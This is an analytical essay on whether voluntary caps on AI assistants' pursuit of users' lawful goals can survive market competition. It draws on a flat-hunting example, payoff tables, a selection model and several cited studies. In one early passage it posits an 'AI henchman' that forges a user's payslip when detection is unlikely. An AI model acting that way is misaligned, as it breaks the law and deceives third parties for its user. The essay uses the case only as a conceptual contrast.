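# Market selection against capped AI assistants and the stability of voluntary goal limits

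## What is a capped AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching, writing messages, filling in forms, making bookings and paying. A capped AI assistant pursues what its user wants only up to a certain limit, even when going further would be legal and the user would like more. The limit is voluntary if no law requires the developer to impose it, which leaves competitors free to sell assistants without one. Whether voluntary limits can survive competition depends on what they limit. A cap is easily confused with other restraints, especially the rule that an assistant must obey the law.

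### Three assistants look for a flat

Suppose a tenant, Mara, asks an assistant to find her a two-bedroom flat in a city where flats are scarce. She would be content with a dry flat within half an hour of work for no more than 1,500 euros a month, but she would be happier with one that was bigger, cheaper and closer to work.

A capped assistant reads the listings and applies for a handful of flats that fit the description. It stops looking when a landlord accepts, even though a better flat may come up the week after.

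An uncapped assistant pursues Mara's goal as far as it can within the law, so it treats the adequate flat as a fallback. It checks every listing site each minute, writes to four hundred landlords, books viewings that Mara will probably never attend, and offers sitting tenants money to leave early. In this example, no law in her city forbids any of this, but much of the burden still falls on other people. Landlords have to sort through the messages, and families who search by hand find the viewing slots gone.

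*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) calls the third assistant an AI henchman, an agent that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when doing so serves that user. It runs the whole campaign and also edits Mara's payslip to show a higher salary, provided the landlord is unlikely to check. A henchman weighs the risks of breaking the law. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would harm the enterprise far more than a faster trip would help it.

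### The definitions, formally

Let A be the set of all plans open to the assistant, L the subset of lawful plans, and U(a) the value of plan a to the user, after subtracting any expected punishment that would fall on her. Then:

- The henchman picks the plan in A that maximises U(a).
- The uncapped law-following assistant picks the plan in L that maximises U(a).
- The capped assistant picks a plan that maximises min(U(a), c), the smaller of U(a) and a ceiling c.

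Suppose an adequate flat is worth 70 to Mara, the best lawful campaign would get her one worth 90, and the same campaign with a forged payslip would be worth 95 after allowing for the risk of discovery. The henchman forges the payslip, and the uncapped law-following assistant runs the best lawful campaign. With the cap c set at 70, the capped assistant gains nothing by going past an adequate flat, because every plan worth 70 or more counts as 70.

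The definition of the capped assistant leaves open whether it chooses from A or from L, and this is where a cap differs from a side constraint. A side constraint is a rule that excludes certain actions without limiting how much of the goal the assistant pursues by other means. "Choose only from L" is a side constraint. It changes what the assistant may do, whereas the ceiling changes how much the assistant is trying to achieve. A designer can impose either restriction, both or neither:

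| | Lawful plans only | Any plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling at 70** | Applies honestly for adequate flats, then stops | Forges a payslip to secure an adequate flat, then stops |
| **No ceiling** | Writes to four hundred landlords | Writes to four hundred landlords and forges the payslip (the henchman) |

So a capped assistant can be a criminal with modest ambitions, and a scrupulously legal one can be relentless.

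The set L is less clear-cut in practice than its definition suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize obedience to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), rather than to literally every law. They would let an AI agent run some legal risk in doubtful cases, and they think the argument is strongest where agents do the work of government officials. "Law-following assistant" here means an assistant whose designer intends it to refuse illegal actions even when they would benefit the user, with the same leeway about which laws count and how to handle doubtful cases.

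A cap binds on a task when the assistant would have done more for the user without it. In a bad month, when the best lawful flat in the city is worth only 65 to Mara, a cap of 70 does not bind, and she could not tell from the result whether her assistant was capped. Caps probably do not bind on plenty of ordinary work either, such as converting a file or summarising a contract, because a capped assistant can finish the job as well as an uncapped one.

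### Why put a ceiling on a lawful want?

Some wants have no end. In his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever the situation of their neighbours, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He thought that a rich enough society could meet the absolute needs. The relative ones might be insatiable, since the standard rises along with everyone's income. Mara's wish for a dry flat near work is absolute. A wish for a nicer flat than her colleagues have is relative, and it has no natural stopping point, least of all once the colleagues have assistants too. (Economists call goods of this sort positional.)

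People pursued relative wants long before AI, but fatigue limited how far they went. Writing to four hundred landlords used to take weeks, so hardly anyone did it and legislatures had no reason to forbid it. A capable assistant removes the effort, but the conduct is still legal. The case for caps is largely that they deliberately restore some of the restraint that fatigue used to provide.

Another reason to cap an assistant is that the goal it is given may contain errors. Whatever Mara types is an incomplete description of what she cares about. Her words match her real wishes for ordinary flats but may differ from them at the extremes. For example, the cheapest lawful two-bedroom in the city might belong to an elderly landlord who doesn't know current rents, and Mara might be ashamed to have got it that way. An assistant that stops at an adequate flat is less likely to reach a case where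 her instruction and her wishes differ.

The worry grows with scale. If Mara were a conglomerate and the flat were market share, an assistant that pursued the goal without limit, lawfully and with large resources, could concentrate a great deal of power in the hands of whoever instructs it. Making assistants more obedient would not help, because this could happen even if the assistant did precisely what its owner asked.

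One objection to a cap is that the user loses something the law entitles her to. Another is that whoever picks c decides how much is enough for somebody else. The second objection is weaker against a law-following rule, because legislatures set its limits in public. *Law-Following AI* counts this democratic legitimacy as one of the attractions of aligning AI to law. A ceiling that a company chose for itself lacks that legitimacy.

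Users can also get around a cap. If it applies to each task separately, Mara can take the flat worth 70 and ask for a better one the next morning. Or she can ask one assistant to plan how to get the best flat in the city, then give the plan's forty steps, each modest on its own, to another assistant one at a time. To limit her overall goal, a provider would have to track it across tasks and so remember a good deal about her. A cap may also be too high to restrain anyone. For example, "earn exactly ten billion euros for my company" is formally a bounded goal.

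### Ways to build one

The oldest idea is satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s. A satisficing assistant accepts any plan a whose utility U(a) is at least a threshold c.

A satisficer can still maximise, because a plan worth 90 also clears a threshold of 70. If its search finds the four-hundred-landlord campaign first, the campaign passes the test and the assistant may run it. The formula min(U(a), c) has the same flaw, since it gives plans worth 70 and 90 the same score when c is 70. To get an assistant that stops, the designer has to add a tie-break, such as "among the sufficient plans, take the one that disturbs other people least".

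Uncertainty makes matters worse, because a cap on the result then doesn't limit the assistant's effort. Suppose each landlord's acceptance has a one in twenty chance of falling through, Mara gets nothing if they all do, and the assistant maximises the expected value of min(U(a), c). With one acceptance the expected value is 0.95 × 70 = 66.5. A second, independent acceptance raises it to about 69.8 and a third to about 69.99. If nothing in its objective penalises extra applications, the assistant never has a reason to stop, and it ends up holding a dozen flats off the market to make it nearly certain that Mara gets one.

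Aspiration-based agents aim for an expected result equal to a target value, rather than at least that value, so overshooting is as much a miss as undershooting. Before each step, the agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could still reach after each possible action. It then picks one action that would tend to undershoot and one that would tend to overshoot, and chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After seeing the result, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps and repeats the process. If the agent's model of its surroundings is correct and the target was feasible at the start, the expected result provably equals the target.

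An agent can hit its target on average and still be unsafe. If doing nothing scores 0 and the all-out campaign scores 90, an agent could reach an expected value of exactly 70 by running the campaign with probability 7/9 and otherwise doing nothing. It would then be as extreme as a maximiser most of the time. The design therefore favours intermediate actions and adds separate safety criteria, such as a preference for plans that change little in the world.

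An assistant that maximises min(U(a), c) is indifferent when a flat worth 85 turns up by luck, so it may as well take it. An agent that aims at 70 has a reason to reject that flat. Aiming for an exact value makes sense for a room temperature or a stock of groceries, but an agent that does so is an odd product to sell for a want where Mara would always welcome more. The proof also assumes a fixed decision procedure that works from an explicit model of the task. Today's commercial assistants do not have that form, because their behaviour emerges from training large neural networks.

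A budget is a simple kind of cap. The assistant maximises U(a) subject to cost(a) ≤ b, where cost(a) is the money, hours, messages or compute that plan a uses. An auditor can check from the logs whether the assistant stayed within its budget, but nobody can check from them whether a result was "adequate". A budget counts as a cap because it limits every route to the goal, although it resembles a side constraint in ruling out some plans. A side constraint such as a ban on forgery leaves the honest routes unrestricted. However, a budget does not fix the result. A better model achieves more with the same budget, so b would have to shrink as models improve to keep the assistant's reach constant.

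### Who sets the ceiling?

Users often set limits on what an assistant does. In one example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) document on how its models should behave, a user asks the assistant to arrange a business trip to London. The assistant proposes a scope, including a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, and asks her to confirm or correct it. She can raise the budget whenever she likes. Competition gives developers no reason to remove such a limit, because the customer wanted it.

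Legislatures can set ceilings too. If Mara's city limited each household by law to twenty applications a month, the limit would become part of the boundary of L. Every law-following assistant would respect it, so no provider would lose customers to a law-abiding rival because of the limit.

A provider's cap has neither support. The user cannot lift it and competitors need not copy it. The question of stability concerns these caps.

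Providers already ration compute. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company shortened one model's default thinking time after observing that users preferred faster responses, and that its coding tool offers a switch to a smaller model when a user reaches 90% of a five-hour usage limit. These limits are technically caps, but OpenAI sets them according to costs and customers' preferences and changes them when either changes, so competition over them resembles price competition. The harder case is a cap that a provider keeps even though customers would pay to remove it.

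### What current specifications contain

OpenAI's rules for its models include side constraints and limits set by users, but the provisions on instructions, autonomy, side effects and legal compliance do not cap how far an assistant may pursue a user's lawful goal.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules that users and developers cannot override as "mostly prohibitive". These rules bar conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break laws, or undermine the model's ranking of instructions. Within those bounds, OpenAI says it aims to maximise users' freedom. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and a reply that dwells on whether such a business is ethical counts as a violation.

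Several provisions of the Model Spec resemble caps. The assistant must work within an agreed scope, which can record a maximum cost and a deadline and must include a shutdown timer. The timer comes closest to a provider's cap because OpenAI imposes it, but it only pauses the work, which resumes if the user confirms a new scope. If a broader scope would substantially improve the result, the assistant should tell the user and ask for approval, which is nearly the opposite of stopping at "enough". Another rule requires actions to be proportionate to the objective and to have few side effects, including on people other than the user. This rule limits how the assistant pursues the objective, but the user still decides how large the objective is. A ban on accumulating money-like resources, such as compute or credentials, applies to aims the model might adopt for itself.

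Some of OpenAI's rules are stricter than the law. The Model Spec forbids help with political persuasion that targets the weak points of a particular person or group, much of which is lawful. This is a side constraint, because the model may still write a persuasive speech for a general audience. OpenAI's separate usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. The rule against producing messages at scale is closer to a cap because it limits volume, but it applies only to politics and doesn't limit users' lawful goals in general.

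The rules on scope and side effects date from September 2025. OpenAI does not mention a ceiling on users' goals in its summaries of later updates, through the update of 18 August 2026.

There is less evidence about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *Law-Following AI* quotes an earlier version of Claude's constitution, the document of principles Anthropic trains it on. The quoted principle favours the response least associated with "planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". This is also a side constraint, but one sentence from an older version does not show what the current constitution contains.

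In its Model Spec, OpenAI says it gives wide latitude to developers, the firms that build products on its models, and trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". A cap on a lawful goal would be such a rule if users noticed and minded it.

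## Do users and firms want assistants without a cap?

OpenAI expects an open market to punish firms that restrict their users too much. This applies to caps only if customers dislike them, and whether they do depends on whether they are asked about their own assistant or other people's. Someone looking for a flat can want an uncapped assistant for herself and also want every other flat-hunter in the city to have a capped one. These wishes are consistent, but a company can sell her only her own assistant, not limits on her rivals' assistants. A market could therefore remove caps that most of its customers would like everybody to have.

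### What a buyer wants for herself

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that people will use obedient AI mostly to raise their own consumption. In American data from 2019, gifts and charity made up about 3.1% of the median household's spending, and most of the rest went on the household. Barnett treats an AI that does what its owner wants as extra wealth, and people who are many times richer than their ancestors still spend mainly on themselves, their families and their friends. Developers could build a benevolent AI that worked for humanity at large, but he expects few people to buy it, for the same reason that employers hire workers to work for them and not for the world.

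This is plausible as a prediction about benevolent AI, but a capped assistant isn't benevolent, since it still works only for Mara. The fact that people buy for themselves doesn't show that they reject caps unless they also keep wanting more of whatever the assistant provides. Household budgets can't establish that, because a family that gives 3% to charity may still have all the furniture it wants.

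In response to the objection that selfish desires run out as people get rich, Barnett says this is unclear, because people today don't obviously give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did. Even if wealth does make people content, they may still prefer uncapped assistants, because some apparent contentment is only fatigue, which assistants remove. Someone who would stop searching after ten listings because they were tired has no reason to make the assistant stop there too. So at the same price, most buyers would presumably choose the uncapped assistant for any task where they noticed a difference.

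That is still an inference from how people shop in general. When people choose between actual AI agents, they don't simply pick the one that gets them most. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, ran an online experiment in which 243 people, in 81 groups of three, traded coloured chips. Each player had private values for the colours and earned a bonus for finishing with more value than they started with. Every group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each:

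- An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could accept or change.
- A Coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

The Advisor, the Delegate and the Coach all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has since been superseded, and players could ignore the AI and act alone on any turn. Afterwards the researchers asked players which one they would want if they played again. The Advisor got 44% of the choices, the Delegate 19% and the Coach 15%, while 21% were for no AI.

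Yet groups seem to have done best with the Delegate. In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI captured about 54% of the greatest possible gains. Access to the Delegate raised this by an estimated 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point for the Advisor and about 3 for the Coach. The p-value for the Delegate's effect rises from .033 to .10 once the researchers correct for having tested three kinds of help, so the word "significant" in the abstract is too strong. The estimated gain in a player's own earnings is smaller and also not statistically significant. These results therefore only suggest a mismatch between what players preferred and what served them best.

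Players who preferred the Advisor often mentioned control. One liked it because "I still have full control". The researchers deliberately did not tell players that the AI bargained better than people do, so some of them may have been guarding against a bad agent. The time limit also favoured the Delegate, because players had sixty seconds to make a proposal and those with an Advisor or a Coach spent about ten of them waiting for the model.

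Users can want control over decisions without wanting a capped assistant. An uncapped Advisor could recommend the most aggressive lawful move every time and still leave the decision to its user. But people who approve each move do seem to add some restraint, which they can't do when they delegate the whole task. Players changed 29% of the proposals they had requested from the Advisor, and when they did, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37% of the time.

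Zhu and colleagues did not offer a capped agent or ask what anyone would pay for any of the three agents they did offer. To measure what people would pay to remove a cap, researchers could give them two assistants that differ only in the cap, on a task where the cap binds, and find the price difference at which they switch. Without such a figure, the claim that customers would pay to remove a cap rests on general assumptions about consumers.

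The theoretical case is stronger for firms. A household can decide its home is big enough, but a firm whose owners want profit has no comparable stopping point, and a manager who stops at "enough" may have to explain this to the owners. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, gives the example of an agent that might be told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The owner would presumably welcome $2 million too, so the stated figure is a target rather than a cap.

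(People and firms do sometimes buy limits on themselves, such as a spending lock, but they buy those because the limit helps them.)

### Wants that depend on other people

A buyer who wants more can harm others when she is after a positional good. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that economic growth cannot supply to everyone, such as an unspoilt view or a job at the top of a hierarchy. He compared pursuing them to standing on tiptoe in a crowd where everybody does the same and nobody sees better. Robert Frank, another economist, built much of his work on the idea that people therefore spend too much on getting ahead, because each ignores how this sets others back.

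To find out how common such wants are, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, you earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. In one of their surveys, 33% chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. With all the incomes four times as high, 48% did. This fits Keynes's guess that relative needs would matter more once people had met their absolute ones, though one pair of questions is weak evidence for it.

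Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked a large sample of the German population questions of this type. Positional answers were most common for household income and the IQ of one's own children. People already give AI assistants work related to both, such as job applications and tutoring.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes these surveys, arguing that the answers depend on how the survey is constructed and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income rather than relative income. The criticism is partly fair, because respondents never have to live with the option they choose. The answers are also ambiguous. A respondent might choose the $50,000 world out of envy, or because she worries that neighbours earning $200,000 would outbid her for decent flats.

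The second motive is enough to make caps matter, because two people who feel no envy can still need the same flat. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* similarly argues that positional competition in general often imposes large, tangible economic costs, as well as hurt feelings, on people who are ill-equipped to avoid them.

### Two buyers and one flat

Suppose Mara and another tenant, Jonas, both want a flat that each values at 10. A capped search costs 1 and an uncapped search costs 4, counting fees, compute and nuisance to the user. If both tenants have the same kind of assistant, each gets the flat half the time. If only one has an uncapped assistant, that tenant gets the flat 90% of the time.

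If both assistants are capped, each tenant expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If both are uncapped, each expects 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. If only one is capped, the tenant with the uncapped assistant expects 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 and the tenant with the capped one expects 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. The table gives Mara's result first and Jonas's second.

| | Jonas capped | Jonas uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara capped** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
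| **Mara uncapped** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mara does better with an uncapped assistant whether Jonas's is capped (5 against 4) or uncapped (1 against 0). Jonas faces the same payoffs, so both choose uncapped assistants and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each with capped ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without caps, the tenants together spend 8 on the search instead of 2, though the city still has just one flat to let.

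Mara would pay up to 1 to have her own cap lifted, whatever Jonas does. If both were already uncapped, she would pay up to 3 for a rule that capped them both. The flat is an ordinary good, since it shelters her whether or not Jonas has a better one, but the search is positional because her four hundred messages help her only to the extent that Jonas sends fewer.

The result depends on the value of the flat and the cost of computing. Lifting the cap raises Mara's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, worth 4, and costs an extra 3. She and Jonas would both keep the cap for a flat worth less than 7.5. Cheaper computing strengthens the temptation to lift it. If an uncapped search cost only 1.5, each tenant would gain 3.5 by switching to it, though the race would then leave them only half a point worse off than if both had kept the cap. The table leaves out the landlords, who have to read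 the messages, and cheaper computing for tenants doesn't reduce the landlords' burden.

A race can also do some good. Suppose the flat is worth 20 to Mara, who has a sick child and needs to live near the hospital, and only 4 to Jonas. Two capped assistants would give it to Jonas half the time, and the pair would lose 16 in value each time. If Mara alone goes uncapped, he gets it one time in ten. The average loss falls from 8 to 1.6, which easily justifies the extra 3 she spends on searching, and it would not be worthwhile for Jonas to go uncapped too. A cap that treated them alike would suppress a useful signal of how much each of them needs the flat. The signal is crude, because people who can afford more searching will also send it.

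Now suppose Mara asks her assistant to work out what triggers her migraines, using her diary and the medical literature. A capped search costs 1 and stops after finding one habit worth changing, which is worth 6 to her, for a net gain of 5. An uncapped search costs 4 and also finds a second trigger, which brings the total value to 10, for a net gain of 6. If Jonas has migraines too, with the same costs and benefits, the uncapped assistant is better for both of them, because neither person's choice affects the other's gain. A rule that capped both assistants would reduce each person's net gain by 1 and help nobody.

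A company that sells assistants could not tell the two cases apart from its sales, because in both the customer will pay up to 1 to have the cap lifted. The company can infer that the cap binds, but not whether it spares her a race with others or only leaves her headache untreated. A developer who wanted caps only where they did some good would have to look at the task. Many tasks mix the two cases. For example, a better job application may help an employer find the right person, and it may also just lower another applicant's ranking.

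### Assistants that bargain

The same structure can arise when assistants negotiate. Hadfield and Koh start from the old observation that bargainers often do better by sending a representative who is less desperate for a deal than they are. People can choose only among the human representatives available, but the owner of an AI agent can, in principle, choose its preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh describe a preference selection game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over a surplus. They warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys some of the surplus, but they do not solve a model of it.

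For example, suppose two agents are dividing 10 units of money. A capped agent accepts any adequate share, while an uncapped agent holds out for as much as it can get. Two capped agents split the money 5 and 5. An uncapped agent facing a capped one gets 8 and leaves 2. Two uncapped agents fail to agree half the time and split evenly otherwise, so each expects 2.5. Each owner then prefers an uncapped agent whichever kind the other side has, but when both use one, half the money is lost on average to failed negotiations.

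The incentive to buy an uncapped agent would change if deadlock were more common. If two uncapped agents failed to agree 70% of the time, each owner would expect only 1.5, less than the 2 that a capped agent would have accepted. A capped agent would then be the better purchase against an uncapped opponent, so some caps could survive in such a market.

Hadfield and Koh also point out that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought. In the version where deadlock occurs half the time, lifting the cap is worth 3 to an owner whose opponents are capped and 0.5 to one whose opponents are not. An experiment on willingness to pay would therefore have to specify which assistants everyone else was using. A figure from a market full of capped assistants could be several times too high for a market without them.

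More capable agents do not necessarily exploit the people they deal with. In chip games where the Delegate was available, players who never used it for a proposal earned about 22% more than players in the earlier games without AI. That difference is also not significant after correction for multiple tests (.16), and Zhu and colleagues warn that the players who chose to play by hand may have been skilled bargainers. Still, there is no sign of exploitation. Players in the chip game had a lot to gain by trading, and people tended to propose trades that were too small. Everyone also had access to the same agent, and nobody could instruct theirs to be tougher than the others.

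### What happens to people without an assistant

When others have better assistants, people may bear some of the cost indirectly, through prices. Many firms advertise a low price and recover the money through fees that careful customers avoid. If assistants help half the customers avoid the fees, the firm may raise the advertised price for everyone, so customers without assistants would pay for the savings of those who have them.

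Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market where language models played the renters, the assistants and six sellers. Each contract contained a refuelling charge, which the renter alone could avoid, by filling the tank, and a pre-selected add-on, which an assistant could cancel online. Huang and Xiao gave assistants to half of the two hundred renters. They also followed a fixed group who never had one, and ran matching copies of each market in which either no assistants arrived or the sellers could not adjust.

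Renters with assistants that could act for them saved $13.7 a day when sellers did not respond, and $8.7 a day after sellers adapted. About $5 came from lower bills, and the rest came from assistants completing bookings. Renters without help sometimes never finished booking a car and had to take taxis.

Unassisted renters paid $0.4 more a day, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.3, so there may have been no effect. A simpler simulation without language models had predicted that they would pay $3.6 more. Sellers raised their daily rates, but they also dropped fees for everyone, including unassisted renters. The outcome varied with the sellers. In a version with high fees and renters who did not read the terms, unassisted renters paid $5.6 more. In another, with a different family of models in every role, they paid $4.7 less.

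This is not evidence that uncapped assistants are harmless. The simulation compares assisted renters with unassisted ones, and the assistant's job ends once it has booked a car and cancelled the add-on, so a sensible cap would not constrain it. Renters who ended up without a car had failed to finish booking, rather than losing the last car to someone else's assistant. The simulated renters were also unlike real shoppers. They opened the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas a field study found that between 0.1% and 1% of real shoppers opened a software licence. Huang and Xiao accordingly present their market as one plausible part of an assisted economy. It offers little guidance on the flat, where one person's success is another's failure.

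### What buyers want everyone to have

Mara and Jonas would both be better off under a rule that capped them both, but real people in their position may not recognise this or want the rule. The classic example comes from ice hockey. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a magazine report on why professional players refused to wear helmets, even after a stick had fractured the skull of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Their reasons included vanity, fear of ridicule and the belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without was foolish and that he did so because the others did. If the league required helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, swore that he would wear one from then on, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew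 he did not.

According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players always skate without helmets when the choice is theirs, but almost always favour a rule requiring them when they vote in secret. The column gives no count of such votes, so the claim is best taken as an illustration.

Ridicule of players who wear helmets fades once enough of them do, so a big enough group could change the custom without a rule. The competitive disadvantage doesn't fade in this way. Tenants with capped assistants face the same kind of disadvantage, since in the flat example Mara gains by removing her cap even if Jonas keeps his. Schelling defines k as the size of the smallest group whose members come out ahead by restraining themselves even though everyone else carries on. With two tenants, k is two. In larger populations, k may be unreachable, as in Schelling's example of whaling, where enough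 indiscriminate whalers can make restraint pointless for any number of others. Similarly, if a few hundred uncapped assistants still message every landlord in the city, the capped households may gain nothing from one another's restraint.

The closest evidence with money at stake comes from social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students in which the students' answers had real consequences. Brookings (2026) reports that students who used TikTok were willing to pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, and $39 when fewer others on campus were using it. The same students were willing to pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, themselves included, although the researchers had expected to have to pay them to accept this. Including students who did not use the app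 raised the average to $43.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which active users of a product would prefer that it did not exist. TikTok is not an assistant, and switching an app off for a month is a much blunter measure than capping a search. Still, the study implies that strong sales of uncapped assistants would not show that their buyers are glad these assistants exist. It also suggests a design for the missing experiment on caps, which would ask people what they would pay to lift their own cap, then what they would pay to lift everybody's, and check whether the second figure is negative.

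A survey experiment on working hours found a smaller gap. In *Keeping Up by Working More*, Obst (2025) asked German university students to choose between €4,000 more a year and five fewer hours of work a week for an imagined future relative, who earned €26,000 a year for a 35-hour week. When the choice affected only the relative, and half of his colleagues were taking the money, 47% of the students chose the money. When the same choice applied to the relative and all his colleagues, so that nobody could fall behind, 36% still chose it. The choices were hypothetical, and a shift of 11 percentage points means that most students would have chosen the same way without a common rule.

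The research organisation Forethought applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*. It imagines asking all users how they would want AI models to behave in every situation, including when somebody else is the user. It suggests that they might want models to steer people gently towards actions that benefit everyone, and away from actions that harm others more than they benefit the person taking them. As in the flat example, someone who wants her own assistant uncapped may change her mind once she considers the assistants working against her.

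Forethought offers no survey to support this and hedges the claim with "might". Its article also argues for behaviour other than a cap, such as pointing out a flood risk that a city planner had not asked about. This behaviour trades off only slightly against helpfulness to the user and gives way to other rules. A person who considered all situations would have no reason to want a cap in every one, since she would want one on the race for the flat but not on the search for migraine triggers.

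Even in the case of the flat, the tenants will agree only if neither is much more likely to win. Suppose Mara can afford a better model than Jonas, and hers wins 90% of the time when both are uncapped. She then expects 5 from the race and 4 from mutual restraint, so she would vote against the rule. She would do the same at any winning rate above 80%. Firms with the best models or the largest computing budgets are in Mara's position, and they have more influence over which assistants the market offers than the people who lose to them.

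Agreement among the competitors doesn't guarantee a good rule either. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence of the same problem at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Sellers who used such algorithms would be content for all of them to compete less, just as Mara and Jonas would be content to search less, but the sellers' customers would pay more as a result.

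## How does competition remove a cap?

Caps can disappear from a market even though nobody sets out to abolish them. This takes six steps:

1. The cap binds on some of the tasks that customers bring.
2. Customers notice that they are getting less than they could.
3. Some of them switch to an uncapped assistant.
4. Their money goes with them, so the uncapped product has more to spend on development and advertising.
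5. Other companies copy the product that is growing.
6. The developer of the capped assistant raises the cap or makes it optional.

The weakest step is probably customers noticing what the cap makes them miss. Mara's capped assistant finds her a flat worth 70 and stops. She never sees the flat worth 90, so she can't compare the two unless a colleague with a different assistant moves into it. A firm that uses assistants to place advertisements can notice more easily, because it can run two side by side for a month and compare sales. Customers also notice sooner when the cap is disclosed. If the assistant reports that it stopped because the flat was adequate, Mara learns that there was more to find, so a developer may lose her sooner by being open about the cap than by hiding it.

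The last step can begin before any customers leave. Suppose two developers both cap their assistants at 70 when the best lawful result is worth 90. If one moves to 75, its customers get 7% more on every task where the cap binds. The other then has a reason to go to 80, and both have a reason to keep raising their caps until they reach 90, where the cap no longer binds. Making the cap optional is quicker. The cap then becomes a limit the user sets, like a travel budget, and it lasts only if she wants it or never changes the default.

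### A simple selection model

How fast this goes depends on how much the cap costs its users. Let x be the capped assistants' share of all use, so that the odds of capped to uncapped use are x/(1 − x). Suppose these odds shrink each month by a factor of 1 − d, where

d = (share of tasks on which the cap binds) × (proportional loss on those tasks).

If the two kinds start with equal shares, the odds after t months are (1 − d)^t. On the flat, Mara loses 20 out of a possible 90, or about 22%. If the cap binds on 4.5% of her tasks and she loses the same proportion each time, d is 1%. If it binds on 45% of them, d is 10%.

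| Monthly disadvantage d | Capped share after 1 year | After 3 years | Time to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 41% | 18 years |
| 3% | 41% | 25% | 6 years |
| 10% | 22% | 2% | 21 months |

The model assumes that a 1% difference in value produces a 1% difference in use, but nobody has measured this for assistants. If customers reacted three times as strongly, a 1% disadvantage would have the effect of a 3% one. The model also assumes that the assistants are otherwise equal. A capped assistant that was 1% better at everything would cancel out a d of 1%, and gaps that small open and close constantly as developers release new capabilities.

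A simulated market suggests that competition exaggerates large differences in quality but doesn't reliably reflect small ones. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which ten users chose among six or seven language models for factual questions and updated their preferences according to whether each answer was correct. Qwen3, the best model by a wide margin, would have had 29% of the traffic if traffic had followed test scores, but it ended up with 58% in the version of the simulation where it was present from the start. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost identical test scores, yet DeepSeek got at least twice Llama's traffic in the second half of both versions. Ten users is a very small sample, and real buyers often can't mark an answer right or wrong. But if real markets behave at all like this, a d of 10% could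 be worse for a capped assistant than the table implies, while the effect of a d of 1% could be too small to distinguish from chance.

Switching costs can stop selection altogether. In the table, even a tiny disadvantage wins eventually, because some users move every month. In reality, moving to another assistant means giving up saved history, connected accounts and habits. Suppose an assistant is worth V a month to a user who looks H months ahead, and switching costs her k. She moves only if

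d × V × H > k.

If V is 100 euros and a user looks a year ahead, a d of 1% is worth 12 euros to her and a d of 10% is worth 120. If users' switching costs are spread evenly from 0 to 60 euros, then at a d of 1%, the fifth of capped users with costs below 12 euros leave, and the capped share drops from 50% to 40% and stays there, while at a d of 10%, all of the capped users leave.

This protection weakens over time because new customers have no history or accounts to move. If newcomers replace 2% of users each month and all choose uncapped assistants, the 40% falls to 31% after a year and 19% after three. Switching costs also protect a developer only from its rivals. If the same company sells an uncapped mode, Mara can switch to it with one click and keep her history and accounts.

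### What experiments show

None of the published experiments discussed here has put a capped assistant into a market, but two found that competitive pressure changed the behaviour of language models in other ways.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a population of twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market charged 500 for a wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for mistakes but 1 for each token of output (a word or part of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of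 one from the five most profitable survivors.

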